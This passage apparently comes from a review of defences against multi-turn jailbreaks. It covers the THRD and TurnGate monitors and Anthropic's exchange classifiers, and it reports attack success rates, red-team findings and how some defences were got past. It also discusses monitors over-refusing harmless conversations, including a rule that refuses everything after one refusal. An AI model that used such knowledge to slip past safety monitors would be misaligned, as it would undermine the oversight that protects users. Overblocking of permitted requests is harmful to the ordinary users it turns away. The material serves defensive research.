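Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, built a monitor that needs no training because it relies on written instructions to language models. At each turn, one component rates the current message R from 1 to 5. Another reads the conversation so far and labels it safe or unsafe, and a third judges whether a reply may have helped the user towards something harmful. The basic risk score is

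F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × Ω

Ω combines the earlier judgements about the conversation and the reply, and is 0 if neither found a problem. These judgements count most when the current message looks harmless. For "And the widow?", R might be 1. If Ω were 3, the score F would be 4, and the system would refuse because F is above 3.5. If the score is between 2 and 3.5, the system answers cautiously. It also adds a penalty if the score keeps rising, and after one refusal it refuses everything else in that conversation.

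On HarmBench requests, the monitor reduced X-Teaming's success rate from 100% to 4.0% against Qwen2.5-7B and from 86.7% to 1.6% against Llama-3-8B. Ma and colleagues also applied SAGE, a defence designed for single messages, separately at every turn. X-Teaming still succeeded on 86.2% of requests to Qwen and 17.5% of those to Llama. SAGE did much better against Tempest, another automated multi-turn attack, limiting its success rate to 4.9% on Qwen and 6.7% on Llama. Checking each turn separately can stop some multi-turn attacks but is unreliable against others.

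The conversation history was important to the result. Only 18.0% of X-Teaming attacks on Qwen and 29.1% of those on Llama triggered a refusal at the first turn. Without the component that reads the conversation, X-Teaming's success rate on Llama rose from 1.6% to 26.1%. In a separate test with Tempest, shuffling the history before that component read it raised success rates only slightly, from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama. Against Tempest, the monitor seems to have depended more on the content of earlier messages than on their order.

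The models' scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points, but on a single consumer graphics card the monitor added about 15 seconds per turn for Qwen and 22 for Llama. It spent most of that time analysing the conversation history.

Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 9.6% to 12.4% for Qwen and from 16.0% to 18.8% for Llama. These figures probably understate the problem. Ma and colleagues tried several sets of instructions for rating messages and report the set that did best, so those instructions may do worse on new prompts. XSTest also consists of single prompts, so it can't measure the effect of refusing everything after one refusal. If the monitor wrongly refused a bookshop customer at turn three, it would also refuse a later question about opening hours in the same chat. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may be too strict for general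 use.

### Choosing when to block

THRD's third component judges a reply only after the user has received it, so it can't stop the reply that names the murderer. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed TurnGate, a monitor that reads each reply, along with the conversation so far, before the user does. It passes or blocks the reply, and in their tests a block ended the conversation. A monitor that reads only the user's messages can't tell a reply that completes the attack from one that gives only general information.

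The central idea is the closure turn, t*, which is the first turn at which the conversation, including the reply not yet sent, would give a capable person enough information to achieve the harmful goal. In the alibi example, t* is the turn with the reply about the widow. A monitor that blocked the question about the vicar would frustrate ordinary readers, while one that waited until after the reply about the widow would act too late.

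TurnGate's training objective rewards blocking exactly at t* and letting harmless conversations finish. It penalises missed attacks, blocks in harmless conversations and, less heavily, early blocks in harmful ones. In one version, a block at turn b preserves a share b/t* of the conversation's usefulness, so blocking at turn 2 when t* is 4 preserves half. A stricter version squares that share, which gives a quarter.

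Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, as a monitor on 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity, which they created from 400 starting requests of each kind. The harmless conversations use similar technical language, so the monitor can't do well just by reacting to suspicious words. They report that it detects harmful intent substantially better than existing monitors while rarely refusing harmless conversations, and that it also works on other subjects, attacks and target models. The design also makes ordinary users wait, because they can't start reading a reply until the model has finished it and the monitor has checked it.

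Wei, Lee and Erichson retrained TurnGate to test whether its early decisions had to be trained on rewards from many turns later. With the original decision threshold, the versions trained on rewards from further ahead generally did better. When the researchers chose a suitable threshold for each version, the differences nearly disappeared, and the standard deviation of the main score was only 0.16%. A developer may therefore gain more from setting the threshold carefully than from using a more elaborate training method.

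The definition of t* depends on the user's goal, which the monitor has to infer from the conversation. If a chemistry student and an attacker ask the same questions and receive the same answers, a monitor that has only the text must treat them the same way, whatever its threshold. The bookshop avoids this problem because its rule withholds the ending from everyone.

Instead of blocking, a monitor can advise the assistant. The monitor in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) gives the assistant feedback before each reply so that it can adjust its answer. This could let the student continue with a less detailed answer, but the assistant still has to act on the feedback.

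### Anthropic's exchange classifiers

Anthropic has published figures on the cost of running this kind of defence in a large commercial service. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that protect Claude against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous version had separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output, and the output classifier couldn't take the input into account. The new exchange classifier checks the reply in the context of the whole conversation, in batches of tokens as the model writes, whereas TurnGate has to wait for the complete reply.

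Human red-teamers tried to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Anthropic counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. The rate per query fell by about half, but with so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

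The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the old system. Anthropic reduced the compute by having a lightweight classifier screen all traffic and pass about 10% of it to a stronger one. With other improvements, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the original exchange classifier. Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as before.

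The final version starts with a probe that adds very little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed, as in the research on internal drift. This version used less than a fortieth as much compute as the original exchange classifier, which Anthropic used for comparison. An earlier generation had increased the compute needed to run the model by 23%. If the exchange classifier added about the same amount, the final version would add roughly 1%.

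The final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38% for the earlier generation. Anthropic measured this without letting the classifier interfere with users' conversations. The 0.05% includes any real attacks, so the share of harmless traffic flagged can't be much higher. But the classifiers cover only one group of weapons, and a monitor for every kind of harm would probably flag more. Cunningham and colleagues don't separate multi-turn attacks from single messages, so their results can't be compared with THRD's.

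### Why rare attacks mean many false alarms

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and that a monitor catches 95% of attacks but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. A million conversations would include 100 attacks, and the monitor would catch 95 of them. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, which is about 105 false alarms for each attack it catches. With b as the share of conversations that are attacks, d as the share of attacks caught and f as the share of harmless conversations flagged,

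false alarms per attack caught = f(1 − b) / (d × b)

Catching every attack would lower the figure only from 105 to 100, whereas reducing the false-alarm rate f from 1% to 0.05% would lower it to about five. When attacks are this rare, a developer gains far more from reducing false alarms than from catching the last few attacks.

Research datasets can understate how many false alarms a monitor raises for each attack it catches. Half of the conversations in TurnGate's dataset are harmful, and at that rate the same monitor would catch about 95 attacks for each false alarm. Tests such as XSTest can overstate refusals, because their prompts are chosen to look dangerous. An over-refusal rate of 12.4% on such a test doesn't mean that one ordinary customer in eight would get a refusal.

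False alarms also become more likely as a conversation gets longer. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, a harmless ten-turn conversation has a 9.6% chance of at least one false alarm. Under THRD's rule, that alarm would end all useful conversation.

A second check on the flagged conversations can greatly reduce false alarms. If it also catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, independently of the first check, the million conversations would produce about 90 detected attacks and 100 false alarms. But two classifiers often make the same mistakes. For example, both might flag a crime writer's questions about poisons.

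The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. Sending the conversation to another classifier uses a little computing power, whereas refusing to answer loses the customer's trust. If a person spent five minutes reviewing each of the 9,999 harmless conversations, the work would take more than 800 hours and expose thousands of innocent people's chats to a stranger.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

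Most multi-turn attacks adjust their messages to the target's replies, so they test a defence more thoroughly than a fixed set of prompts does. An attacker who has studied the defence is harder to stop. CYGNET, for example, stopped every automated attack it was tested against, but human testers got past it.

Guo, Li and colleagues trained MTSA's attacker against the target model, but the last round used the version from before the target's final update. They didn't train a new attacker against the finished model. Ma and colleagues tested THRD against existing attacks and warn that attacks optimised against its instructions or scoring might make it less effective. Shen and colleagues tested TurnGate against attackers that could respond to its decisions during live conversations, but they based these attackers on existing automated methods, which may not find the weaknesses that a person would.

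OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests were more demanding because people could keep revising their attacks on the defended system. Anthropic's testers spent over 1,700 hours on the final version without finding a method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions. The testers had not found one for the preceding two-stage version either, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final version's result may therefore also depend on who tested it and for how long.
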